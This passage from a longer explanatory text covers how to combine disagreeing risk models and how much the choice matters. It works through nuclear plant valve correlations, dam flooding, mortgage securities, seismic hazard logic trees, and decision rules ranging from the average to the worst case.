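In several sample plant models that EPRI surveyed, including the state-of-knowledge correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%. One reason is that the models already include *common-cause failures*, in which one fault disables several components. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands, and 5% of those failures disable both. In a million demands, both pumps then fail from a common cause about 50 times and independently about once. If the correlation triples the independent figure, the total rises by only 4%.

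But Drouin and colleagues warn that neither correction replaces the other, and that they apply to different groups of components. A common-cause group might contain the pumps of a single system, because one bad repair could disable them all. A state-of-knowledge group might contain every pump of that type in the plant, including pumps that no single fault could disable together.

EPRI found that the correlation can be significant where an accident needs several valves to rupture together. In one such accident, high-pressure water from the reactor breaks through closed valves into weaker pipes outside the containment building. Such ruptures are rare, so there is little data on them, and the valves that must fail are often similar. If the rupture rate had an error factor of 10, ignoring the correlation would understate the chance of two ruptures by a factor of seven. Because the leaking water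 bypasses the containment building, an error in this accident's probability matters more than the accident's share of the core-damage total suggests.

The shortcut can also remove an accident from the study. A plant model can contain so many combinations of failures that analysts usually discard those below a cut-off, such as 1 in a billion a year. Suppose a fault that occurs once in 30 years leads to an accident only if all three valves in the earlier example fail. Cubing the average gives the accident a probability of 0.7 in a billion a year, so the analyst drops it. Carrying the disagreement through the calculation gives 8 in a billion, well above the cut-off. Drouin and colleagues think this may matter more for future plants, whose calculated risks are expected to be lower. New designs also have less operating history, so their failure rates are more uncertain.

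American standards for these studies set three levels of detail. At the lowest, analysts may use single best estimates only if the correlation is unimportant in the main accidents. At the middle level, they must carry the uncertainty through the calculation for the important contributors when the correlation matters. At the highest, they must do so for everything. Drouin and colleagues note that showing the correlation is unimportant can take as much work as including it. EPRI allows an analyst who can't do the full calculation to take the size of the correction from a similar plant, but calls this subjective and doesn't recommend it.

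Earthquake studies have handled dependence more crudely. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, describe the usual practice as all-or-nothing. Analysts assume that identical components next to each other all fail if one does, and that different components, or similar ones in different places, fail independently. If an earthquake gives each of two pumps a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 10% under the first assumption, which can overstate the risk, and 1% under the second, which can understate it. Budnitz and colleagues recommend separating what the components share, such as ground motion, from what varies between them, and calculating the chance of joint failure from both.

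### A hundred years at one dam

Over many years the error goes the other way, and the estimate comes out too high. Using 0.28% for every year of a century gives a 24% chance of at least one flood at the dam. Calculating the chance over the century under each model and then averaging gives 18.5%.

| Period | Average reused every year | Disagreement carried through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.7% | 2.7% |
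| 100 years | 24% | 18.5% |
| 1,000 years | 94% | 43% |

Each year without a flood lowers the estimate for the next year, whereas each valve failure raised the estimate for the next valve. After a century without a flood, the estimate is down to 0.14%. Reusing the average for every year of that century therefore overstates the flood risk in every year after the first, just as reusing it for every valve understated the risk of another failure after the first.

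The chance that two valves both fail, *p*², curves upwards as *p* rises, while the chance of at least one flood in a century, 1 − (1 − *p*)^100, flattens out as it approaches 100%. By Jensen's inequality, putting the average *p* into these formulas gives too low an answer for the valves and too high an answer for the flood.

So whether the shortcut overstates or understates the risk depends on the question, not on whether the events are spread over sites or years. Over the same century, the chance of two or more floods is 3.2% with the reused average and 6.7% when the models' disagreement is carried through. The shortcut would therefore make a town that could recover from one flood but not two look safer than it is, even though it overstates the chance of at least one flood.

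The effect also appears with a smaller spread, in Luisa Rodriguez's four estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war, which average 1.10%. Applying that average to every year of a century gives a 67% chance of at least one war. Treating the four estimates as competing models, and averaging the century-long risk each one implies, gives 58%. The calculation is only illustrative, because the estimates aren't strictly mutually exclusive.

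It also assumes that whichever estimate is right stays right for a hundred years. If the risk were drawn independently each year, perhaps because it depended mostly on who was in office, a year without war would be no evidence about the next, and 67% would be correct. Some causes of the risk of war probably last for decades and others change with each government, which would put the answer between the two figures.

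### Mortgage-backed securities before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them in slices called *tranches*. Losses from unpaid loans fell on the lowest tranche first, so holders of the senior tranche lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies rated many senior tranches AAA, their top grade.

Suppose a security contains 100 loans, and its senior tranche loses money only if 16 or more default. An analyst gives 90% weight to a model in which each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting, and 10% to a model in which the chance is 20%. The average is 6.5%. If the analyst treats 6.5% as the known default rate, and the borrowers as independent, the senior tranche has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of losing money. Calculating the tranche's chance of loss under each model and then averaging the two results with the same weights gives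 8.7%, or about 1 in 11, which is about 120 times as high. Both methods give each loan a 6.5% chance of default, so checking the loans one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

Adding loans to the pool makes the shortcut less accurate. With 1,000 loans and a limit of 160 defaults, reusing the average gives a negligible risk that the tranche loses money. When both models are carried through the calculation, that risk rises to 10%, because the tranche is almost certain to lose money if the default rate is 20%.

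Banks also built new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), out of tranches from existing ones. Suppose a CDO holds the tranche described above from each of 100 securities, and its own senior tranche loses money only if ten or more of those tranches do. If we reuse the 1 in 1,400 figure and treat the securities as independent, the chance of a senior tranche loss is less than one in a billion billion. But if the default rate is 20%, about 87 of the 100 tranches lose money together, so the real chance is 10%.

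Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, argue that this fragility was built into the products. Modest errors in judging the underlying loans would have done little harm to a holder of ordinary bonds, but they led to large errors in the ratings of tranches and even larger ones in CDOs. They report that in 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar assets, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA.

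The worked example exaggerates one part of the mistake, since rating agencies did allow for some correlation between borrowers, though too little. The default rates they assumed were also too low for a nationwide fall in house prices. It is debatable whether to call this a shared cause or a shared error in the model, because house prices fell across the country but analysts had also relied on records from a period without such a fall. The arithmetic is the same for a single pool of loans, because both concentrate many defaults in the same few cases.

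The weight on the bad case then matters far more than the quality of the typical loan. If the analyst cuts the weight on the 20% default rate from 10% to 1%, the chance that the senior tranche loses money falls from 8.7% to 0.9%, which is still twelve times the figure from the original shortcut. Cutting the lower default rate from 5% to 2% while keeping the 10% weight would barely change the 8.7%.

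## Mean, median or high percentile: earthquake hazard at nuclear plants

A small weight on a bad case can also dominate earthquake estimates for nuclear plants. Since Kulkarni and colleagues introduced logic trees to the field in 1984, engineers have used them to formally combine competing models. A logic tree produces a set of estimates, and engineers still disagree about whether to use the mean, the median or a high percentile.

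### Reading a logic tree

A study of one site produces a *hazard curve*, which gives the annual probability that shaking there will exceed any given strength. Engineers often express the strength as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. The curve depends on how often earthquakes occur nearby and how strongly they shake the site, and experts disagree about both.

Suppose analysts have two models of how often earthquakes occur. They give a weight of 0.6 to a "quiet" model and 0.4 to a "busy" one that predicts four times as many earthquakes. They also have two models of how strongly the ground shakes, and give 0.7 to a "weak" model and 0.3 to a "strong" one. Pairing each earthquake model with each shaking model gives four combinations, and the analysts calculate a hazard curve for each. The table shows three points on each curve.

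| Path | Weight | Chance a year of exceeding 0.1 g | 0.3 g | 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, weak | 0.42 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Quiet, strong | 0.18 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Busy, weak | 0.28 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Busy, strong | 0.12 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 12,500 |
| **Mean** | | 1 in 350 | 1 in 12,300 | 1 in 72,000 |
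| **Median** | | 1 in 500 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| **84th percentile** | | 1 in 250 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The mean is the arithmetic pool of the four paths. At 0.3 g it is

0.42 × 0.00001 + 0.18 × 0.0001 + 0.28 × 0.00004 + 0.12 × 0.0004 = 0.0000814

The median at a given strength of shaking is the probability at which the weights, added in order from the lowest probability to the highest, first reach one half. At 0.3 g the path with the lowest probability has a weight of 0.42 and the next brings the total to 0.70, so the median is that second path's 1 in 25,000. The 84th percentile is the probability at which the total reaches 0.84. The median comes from the quiet, strong path at 0.1 g and from the busy, weak one at 0.3 g, so the median curve doesn't belong to any one of the four paths.

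The mean is 1.4 times the median at 0.1 g, twice the median at 0.3 g and seven times the median at 0.5 g. The busy, strong path has a weight of 12% but contributes a third of the mean at 0.1 g and more than two thirds at 0.5 g.

Engineers usually start from a target probability and look up the shaking. For a target of 1 in 10,000 a year, interpolating between the table's points with straight lines on logarithmic scales gives 0.23 g on the median curve, 0.28 g on the mean curve and 0.30 g on the 84th-percentile curve. These figures are much closer together than the curves' probabilities at a given level of shaking, because the curves are steep and a small change in shaking goes with a large change in probability.

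A second way to take a mean is to find each path's 1-in-10,000 shaking and average the four results, which gives 0.25 g instead of 0.28 g. This is the same operation as severity blending in insurance. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) suggest that it may be the more rational choice, given how engineers use the results in design. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, treat averaging the probabilities as the correct method and note that published studies very rarely state which method they used.

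### Two studies with similar medians

In the 1980s, two large projects estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for one, which covered 69 sites. EPRI sponsored the other, which covered most of the same sites. The Livermore team questioned many experts individually about earthquake sources and ground motion, and combined their answers. The EPRI team put geologists and seismologists into groups to describe the earthquake sources, and its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

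*An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* (Cornell, 1991) compared the LLNL and EPRI results at about 70 sites. The median estimates were quite similar, but the means and 85th percentiles were very different, so the two studies differed mainly in how much uncertainty they assigned to the hazard.

A wider spread raises the mean because probabilities of rare events tend to be lopsided. Suppose the paths' probabilities at some strength of shaking follow a lognormal distribution, so that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of σ, then

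mean / median = exp(σ²/2)

If the hazard estimates are lognormally distributed and one standard deviation is a factor of 2, the mean is 1.3 times the median. If one standard deviation is a factor of 10, the mean is about 14 times the median and lies between the 87th and 88th percentiles. Cornell observed that the mean of a rare hazard often lies near the 85th percentile, because the estimates spread over a factor of 100 or more.

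The US Department of Energy (DOE) needed figures for its own nuclear sites. DOE's *Outline of Steps to Develop Pseudo-Mean Correction Factor* (1992) gives the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median at 0.2 g for each study. The lognormal formula converts this to an approximate ratio of mean to median.

| Study | 85th percentile / median | Mean / median, if lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 3.3 | 2.0 |
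| Livermore, without its fifth ground-motion expert | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Livermore, with that expert | 11.2 | 15 |

If the two studies had the same median, the full Livermore study's mean would be more than seven times EPRI's. Much of the gap comes from one expert's view of ground motion. Leaving out that expert cuts Livermore's ratio of mean to median from 15 to 6.

As a temporary measure, DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) told sites with both sets of results to start from the two median curves, leaving out the fifth expert. Cornell proposed correcting the result upwards to approximate a mean, using a mean 3.6 times the median. DOE (1992) explains that this becomes a factor of only 1.4 to 1.55 in shaking, so it recommends multiplying the median shaking by 1.5. The correction kept the medians, on which the studies agreed, and replaced their conflicting means with a compromise. DOE cancelled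 this guidance in 2001, and its *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (2002) requires designers to use the mean curve.

### The SSHAC guidelines

Nobody fully explained the difference between the two studies. In 1993 DOE, the NRC and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose members included Cornell. It wrote guidelines for future studies instead of ruling on which earlier study was correct. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee concluded that many of the biggest pitfalls were procedural, especially in how analysts used experts.

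The committee separated roles that earlier studies had often confused. A *proponent* argues for one model. An *evaluator* weighs all the models that the data can support, including those of rivals. An *integrator* describes the range of views across the informed technical community and the weight each deserves. The same person may take several roles during a study, but not at the same time. The committee didn't expect experts to agree on a single model, and its method doesn't require them to.

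It also defined four levels of study. At level 1, a small team works from published information. At level 4, a panel of experts meets repeatedly under a facilitator, first to evaluate the models and then to advise on how to represent the community's views. Ideally, discussion should make it fair to use equal weights, but the facilitator can use other weights if equal ones would misrepresent the community.

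This was partly a response to the outlier problem. The report's sponsors warned that under rigid equal weights, "a single outlier input" can determine the final hazard. The guidelines allow a study to give such a view less weight, but an outlier can be right, as Model A might be for the dam. Lowering its weight is defensible if the panel has examined the expert's reasons and found them weak, but not if the only objection is that the figure is far from the others, because that removes disagreement the study should report.

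### The argument for the mean

McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, argue that anyone who needs a single figure for a decision should always use the mean. They say it fits modern interpretations of probability, existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson (2005), in *Against fractiles*, agrees.

This is the same argument as for the arithmetic pool, with paths in place of flood models. In the example, a regulator who used the median at 0.5 g would expect such shaking one seventh as often as the weights imply.

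Engineers who use percentiles object that the mean curve is highly sensitive to the most severe branches of the tree, a point Douglas and colleagues credit to Abrahamson and Bommer (2005). If the busy, strong path's probability at 0.5 g were ten times higher, the mean would be seven times higher, but the median and the 84th percentile would stay the same.

Percentiles do not depend on how bad the worst paths are, which helps if those paths are mistakes and does harm if they aren't. Percentiles can also be less stable than the mean when the weights change. If the analysts halve the weight on the strong-shaking model, from 0.3 to 0.15, the mean at 0.5 g falls by nearly half, from 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 133,000, but the 84th percentile falls tenfold, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000. With thousands of paths, the percentiles would usually move more smoothly, but they can still jump if the paths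 form separate clusters.

Another weakness of percentiles is that they depend on how analysts classify uncertainty. Suppose the analysts decide that the strong and weak models both apply, with 30% of earthquakes shaking the site strongly and 70% weakly. The difference in shaking then counts as chance variation within each path, which leaves the tree with only two paths. At 0.5 g the mean is still 1 in 72,000, but the median rises from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 157,000. The National Academies panel that reviewed the SSHAC report made this point about every percentile curve, including the median.

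The panel recommended relying on the mean alone only if the estimate is unlikely to change during a plant's life. If new evidence could change the mean, the owner should take that into account, because a rise above the legal limit could force expensive rebuilding, while a fall would save little. The panel suggested publishing each expert's own mean curve as a rough guide to how far the overall mean might move.

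### Whether the branches are exclusive and exhaustive

The case for using the mean hazard assumes that exactly one branch of the logic tree is right. Bommer and Scherbaum doubt that the branches of real logic trees are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva raise a further objection in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis). They describe two boys with biased coins. Tim's two coins land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom's three land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But earthquake hazard is more like picking one coin, not knowing which, and tossing it forever. The long-run frequency will then be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, and never 54%.

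They conclude that the mean hazard isn't the true hazard, and that the mean is no better than the median or the mode as a single summary of the distribution. The first conclusion is right, but the second doesn't follow for decisions. Someone betting on the next toss should still use 54%, and a dam owner who can't tell which model is right should use the average of the models' probabilities for next year. The full distribution matters for questions about many tosses, as it did for fifty dams.

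In the coin example, a long record from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time would contradict the mean prediction of 54%, even though the tree included the right coin. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore warn that testing only the mean against observations can lead people to reject a sound set of models.

Their alternative, which they call *ensemble modelling*, treats the branches as a sample from a wider distribution of possible answers and estimates that distribution, so no branch has to be right. They usually use the Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with the same mean and variance as the weighted branches. They tried this for the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna, with a tree that combined five models of earthquake rates with three of ground motion. The Beta distribution fitted the 15 results well in both cities.

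The advantage is that the distribution can include values that no branch gives. If 15 equally weighted results are independent draws, the next draw has a 2-in-16 chance of being the highest or lowest. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore put the chance that the true value lies outside the range of 15 branches at about 13%.

The drawback of ensemble modelling is that the answer depends on the shape of the curve, especially when there are few branches. For the four-path tree at 0.3 g, the Beta distribution gives a 30% chance that the true probability is below the values on all four paths and a 3% chance that it is above them all. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 8% and 2%. Both keep the tree's mean of 1 in 12,300, so ensemble modelling changes the description of the uncertainty but not the arithmetic pool.

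A large tree can also produce results that are hard to interpret. A model of Californian earthquakes with 7,200 paths produced a single hump of results for Los Angeles, which the Beta distribution fitted very well, but two separate humps for Redding, in the north of the state. An analyst has to decide, without being able to tell from the results, whether the values between the humps are truly unlikely or whether the modellers only explored two extremes.

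### Thirty studies compared

The SSHAC guidelines are meant to make studies represent uncertainty properly, but they don't specify how wide the resulting uncertainty should be. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, collected thirty studies from nine countries to see how wide it has been. All but one were for nuclear facilities. Fourteen of the thirty formally followed the guidelines, ten of them at level 3 or 4.

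They compared the studies at return periods from 475 to 100,000 years, using peak ground acceleration and the accelerations that matter for structures that sway once every 0.2 seconds or once a second. Their four measures of the spread all compare strengths of shaking at a fixed return period.

| Measure | Calculation | Range for most studies |
|---|---|---|
| σ_haz | Standard deviation of the natural logarithm of shaking, fitted to the percentile curves | 0.3 to 0.6 |
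| Unc | 100 × log₁₀(84th percentile / 16th percentile) | 30 to 50 |
| *R* | Mean / median | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| σ_μ | √(2 ln *R* / slope of the hazard curve) | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The *R* in this table differs from the mean-to-median ratio in the EPRI and Livermore comparison, which was a ratio of probabilities. Raising *R* to the power of the hazard curve's slope on logarithmic scales converts it into a ratio of probabilities. That slope lay between 1.5 and 3.5 in these studies. Most had an *R* of about 1.2, so their mean probability was roughly 1.3 to 1.9 times the median, even though *R* was close to 1. With a slope of 3, a mean probability 14 times the median corresponds to an *R* of only 2.4.

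Most studies had similar spreads. The spread was about the same at every return period, although estimates of rarer shaking should be more uncertain. The SSHAC level was also expected to matter but made little difference. Level 3 studies had slightly wider spreads on average than studies done outside the guidelines, and their spreads varied less from one study to another. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that strict regulation and the guidelines' influence on studies that didn't formally follow them may have made the two groups alike.

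In 2014, Douglas and colleagues had found a clearer difference at four Swiss nuclear sites, where a level 4 study had a wider spread than a level 2 study covering all of Europe. The 2026 comparison left out regional and national studies, so the earlier difference may have come more from the studies' purposes than from their levels.

Stable regions, which have few earthquakes to learn from, had wider spreads than active ones. Later studies of the same site usually had narrower spreads than earlier ones, but Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for a nuclear waste store, was an exception. A preliminary study there gave a σ_haz of about 0.2 for one-second shaking at a return period of 10,000 years, and the level 4 study that followed gave about 0.5, probably because the researchers had learned how much the first study left out.

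The spread was often lower at the surface of soft soil than in the rock below, although estimating the soil's effect adds uncertainty. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas think this may happen because soil absorbs more of the energy when shaking is very strong, which lowers the highest estimates but not the low ones. They call for more research.

The clearest outlier was the 1994 version of Livermore's own study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Its σ_haz at 10,000 years was about 1.2 for two of the three kinds of shaking, roughly double the average, so its 84th percentile was about 11 times its 16th. A 2005 study of the Krško plant in Slovenia had a σ_haz of around 0.1 for peak acceleration, so its 84th percentile was only about 20% above its 16th. Too narrow a spread is the more dangerous error, because it can come from leaving out credible models, which can make the mean too low. The NRC warns that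 failing to capture this kind of uncertainty can bias the estimated mean.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas prefer σ_haz because it measures the spread directly, and consider *R* a poor measure because a few extreme branches can change it greatly. At the Hanford site in Washington state, *R* rose sharply as the return period grew, while the other three measures stayed nearly constant. That rise matters to anyone who designs for the mean. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas acknowledge that σ_haz doesn't show where the mean lies among the percentiles, so a study can have an ordinary σ_haz and a mean that depends on one unlikely branch. Reporting both σ_haz and *R* would be safer than choosing between them.

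They offer the typical ranges as a check on new studies, where an unusual spread is a reason to look for the cause, such as excellent soil data or a very short earthquake record. They also warn against *anchoring*, or giving earlier studies too much influence, and stress that no spread is right for every site. The thirty studies show what analysts have usually concluded, but not whether the usual spread is wide enough, since nobody has 10,000 years of shaking records to check it against. If analysts adjusted their trees to match the average, later studies would agree more closely even though nobody had learned more about earthquakes.

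## Deciding and reporting without hiding the disagreement

Suppose the law allows the dam at most a 1-in-200 chance of overtopping in any year. The weighted average of the four flood models is 1 in 360, so the dam passes. But Model A, which has a quarter of the weight, gives 1 in 100. If the owner reports only the average, the report is accurate but omits a one-in-four chance that the risk of overtopping is twice the legal limit.

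Four models that all gave 1 in 360 would have the same average, with no weight above the limit.

The average does limit how much danger it can hide. By a result known as Markov's inequality,

weight on models that give *x* or more ≤ average / *x*

With an average of 0.28%, models that give 1% or more can have at most 28% of the weight. Their actual share is 25%, so the dam is close to the worst case that its average permits. A regulator who sees only averages, and wants at most 5% of the weight on models that give 1 in 200 or more, would have to require an average of 1 in 4,000 or lower.

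### When the average is enough

Suppose a flood would cost $1 billion, and a bigger spillway that prevents it would cost $2 million a year over its lifetime. The expected loss without the spillway is $10 million a year under Model A, $1 million under B, $100,000 under C and $10,000 under D. The average is $2.78 million, the same as the average probability times $1 billion, so the spillway is worth building. An owner who has one dam and must decide now needs only the average.

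This works because the loss is proportional to the probability. With a fixed limit, whether the average is the right figure to use depends on the limit's purpose. It is if a government sets the limit to keep down the total number of floods at many unrelated dams. But if the limit is meant to ensure that nobody lives below a 1-in-100 dam, the 25% weight on Model A matters more than the average.

Decisions that risk ruin also require each model's probability, not just the average. In the earlier insurance example, two equally weighted models put the 1-in-200-year loss at $100 million and $500 million, and averaging their probabilities gave a capital requirement of $361 million. With that much capital, the chance of ruin is 1 in 2,600 a year under the low model and 1 in 104 under the high one. The average is 1 in 200, as the rule requires, but there is an even chance that the insurer is running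 almost twice the permitted risk every year. Each model's figure is also needed when losses cluster, as with fifty dams or several identical valves.

Roussos and colleagues, in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, are stricter and would trust an average only if the uncertainty is small and known to be small, there are enough data to score the models, and different scoring rules give similar results. No rare disaster meets all of these conditions comfortably. They are a good test of whether to trust the weights, but an owner who has to decide this year will need some way to weigh the models even if the weights fail the test.

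### What it is worth to find out which model is right

An owner who can wait could also pay for a study. If a perfect study showed which flood model is right, the owner would build the spillway only under Model A. The expected cost would be $0.78 million a year, made up of a quarter of the spillway's $2 million cost and $0.28 million in expected flood losses under the other three models. Building without the study costs $2 million a year, so the information is worth $1.22 million a year.

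The value depends on how much the spillway costs.

| Yearly cost of the spillway | Decision using the average | Value of knowing the right model, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Build | Nothing |
| $2 million | Build | $1.22 million |
| $2.78 million | Either | $1.81 million |
| $4 million | Don't build | $1.50 million |
| $12 million | Don't build | Nothing |

Building is the better choice under every model at $5,000 and under none at $12 million, so the study couldn't change the decision in either case. Information is worth most where the average makes building and not building about equally good.

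Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a survey of old flood deposits points to Model A 90% of the time if A is right and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the survey points to A, A's weight rises to 75% and the owner builds. If not, A's weight falls to 3.6%, the expected loss is $0.71 million a year, and the owner doesn't build. With the $2 million spillway, this imperfect survey is still worth $0.90 million a year. If it costs $3 million and delays building by a year, which adds $0.78 million in expected cost because the dam is unprotected, it pays for itself in a little over four years.

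Sometimes the missing fact is easy to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts on the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected that to happen only after 2030. The institute and a partner organisation then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it, so the 0.3% figure was out of date as an estimate of the current risk.

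Other disagreements are hard to resolve by waiting for evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups whose estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were about 20% and 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They expected one of the best of these questions to close the gap by about 1 percentage point out of 20. Someone who delayed a decision until 2030 to learn that answer would still face almost all of the disagreement.

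### Acting on a high percentile

When waiting won't help, a cautious decision-maker can use a figure above the average. Experts in earthquake engineering dispute whether to use the mean, and Zanetti notes that the usual alternative is the 85th or 90th percentile of the models' estimates. For the dam, both percentiles equal Model A's estimate of 1 in 100, which exceeds the limit. Requiring the 90th percentile to meet a limit means that models with estimates above the limit can have at most 10% of the total weight.

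The main objection to using a percentile is that it ignores how high the estimates above it are, so an owner who relies on it can spend money in the wrong place. Suppose an owner has two dams. For the northern dam, a model with 10% of the weight gives an annual risk of 2%, and for the southern dam, a model with 20% of the weight gives 0.6%. All the other models give practically zero. The average risk is 0.2% in the north and 0.12% in the south. But the 85th percentile is practically zero in the north and 0.6% in the south, so under a limit of 1 in 200 the owner would have to rebuild the southern dam, which is safer on average, and could leave the northern one alone.

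### Acting on the worst model

A stricter rule uses the most pessimistic model on the list, whatever its weight. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, writes the rule for an insurer's capital. With κ as the highest acceptable chance of ruin, such as 1 in 200,

capital = the smallest *x* for which P(loss > *x*) ≤ κ under every model

In the example with two loss models, this gives $500 million instead of $361 million. A less cautious version, which Bradley credits to Dietz and Walker, takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest probabilities and ignores the models in between. With 80% of the weight on the highest, the insurer needs $449 million.

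Bradley objects that neither rule specifies which models to include. If analysts include every model that someone takes seriously, and vary its inputs too, the range becomes so wide that the required capital and premiums are not commercially viable. This doesn't protect the public either, because the people who most need cover can't afford it. But leaving out one alarming model can cut the requirement by more than any new evidence would. The rule also ignores weights, so a model with a 1% chance of being right counts as much as one with a 90% chance.

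Disagreement about caution can also be a reason to trade. In Bradley's example, an insurer considers three possible loss curves and needs about $10 million of capital to keep its risk of ruin below 0.2%. A reinsurer willing to rely on one of the curves needs only $8 million. The reinsurer can therefore take on the rarer losses more cheaply, and the two can share the saving, but the saving is real only if the reinsurer's curve is reasonable.

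### Aversion to disagreement itself

Between the average and the worst case lies a family of rules that give extra weight to pessimistic models when they disagree with the others. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, use one to decide how far to cut emissions. For each model, the decision-maker works out the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed income that would be as good as the gamble the model describes. A function *h* then combines these across models:

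overall value = *h*⁻¹(*w*₁*h*(*c*₁) + *w*₂*h*(*c*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*h*(*c*ₙ))

where *c*₁ is the certainty equivalent under the first model and *w*₁ its weight. The more sharply *h* curves, the more a bad result under one model outweighs a good result under another.

Berger and colleagues express the result as a *distorted probability*, the single probability that would lead an ordinary decision-maker to value the situation in the same way. In their main illustration, the satisfaction that people get from income rises with its logarithm. The distorted probability then simplifies to

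(1/*k*) × ln(*w*₁e^(*kp*₁) + … + *w*ₙe^(*kp*ₙ)), where *k* = (μ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − loss))

Here *p*₁ is the first model's probability, "loss" is the share of income that the catastrophe would destroy, and μ measures the aversion. When μ is 1, the formula gives the plain average.

Berger and colleagues took their probabilities from interviews with 12 climate scientists about a collapse of the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards. Of the 11 who answered, two put the chance of collapse at 90% if warming by 2100 reached 6°C, and three put it at zero. If one expert from each of these two groups gets equal weight, the average probability is 45%. With the loss of 20% of income that Berger and colleagues assume, the distorted probability is 60% when μ is 8, 74% when μ is 20 and 88% when μ is 200.

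The effect on policy depends on whether action reduces the disagreement. Most of the scientists thought a collapse unlikely at low levels of warming, but their answers spread apart as warming increased. Cutting emissions therefore lowers the average probability and moves the world towards conditions where experts agree, which makes deeper cuts more attractive to someone averse to model uncertainty. Berger and colleagues found that this change in disagreement mattered far more than the decision-maker's general taste for precaution. Under their theory, if an action increased the disagreement, the same aversion could be a reason to do less of it, as with an untried spillway design that engineers can't agree about.

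For the dam, this rule changes little unless the loss is close to total. With μ at 200 and a flood that costs 20% of income, the distorted probability is 1 in 313, compared with an average of 1 in 360. If the flood costs 99% of income, the distorted probability is 1 in 118, which exceeds the limit.

The main objection is that no evidence about the hazard can settle the value of μ, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge a debate over whether anyone should decide this way. Suppose the models for one group of dams agree on a 0.28% chance of flooding, while the models for another group disagree but average 0.28%. If the modelling errors are unrelated from dam to dam, both groups will flood about equally often, yet a government averse to model uncertainty would pay more to protect the second group.

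The rule also still needs weights. Berger and colleagues weighted the scientists equally, citing a remark by the researchers who interviewed the scientists that "the route to scientific truth is not a matter of voting". That is a good warning against trusting the majority but an odd defence of equal weights, because they give each expert one vote.

### Matching the range to the stakes

The *confidence approach*, which Brian Hill developed and Roussos and colleagues adapted to sets of models, uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one and widens that range as the stakes rise. Their example is a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. The insurer must hold $100,000 of capital at a cost of 5% a year, so the lowest sensible price is $5,000 plus the expected claim.

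Ten invented models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%. Their average, weighted by past performance, is 0.72%, which gives a price of $5,720. Roussos and colleagues report that underwriters often distrust such averages and multiply them by a safety factor that managers choose with no clear basis. A safety factor of two would raise the price here to $6,440.

The confidence approach reaches its price in four steps.

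1. Start with the best-scoring model, which gives 0.70%, and add the other models in order of score. Each addition keeps the range the same or widens it, until it reaches 0.61% to 0.92%.
2. Sort the ranges into levels of confidence. Here ranges from up to four models count as low confidence, from five to eight as medium, and from nine or ten as high. The insurer first meant to start the high level at eight models, but moved the boundary because the eighth was built for a different region and the modellers doubted it.
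3. Decide how much is at stake and how much confidence that calls for. This contract is the insurer's entire business, so the stakes are fairly high, and the insurer's own policy asks for medium confidence.
4. Take the narrowest range at that level, 0.68% to 0.76%, and price from its worse end.

The price is $5,760. If the stakes had called for high confidence, the worse end would have been 0.91% and the price $5,910. With 20 contracts sharing the cost of capital, the price per contract is $970 using the average, $1,010 using the confidence approach and $1,690 using the doubled probability. Roussos and colleagues see this as the method's advantage over arbitrary safety factors, because it adds caution where the stakes justify it and avoids turning away good business.

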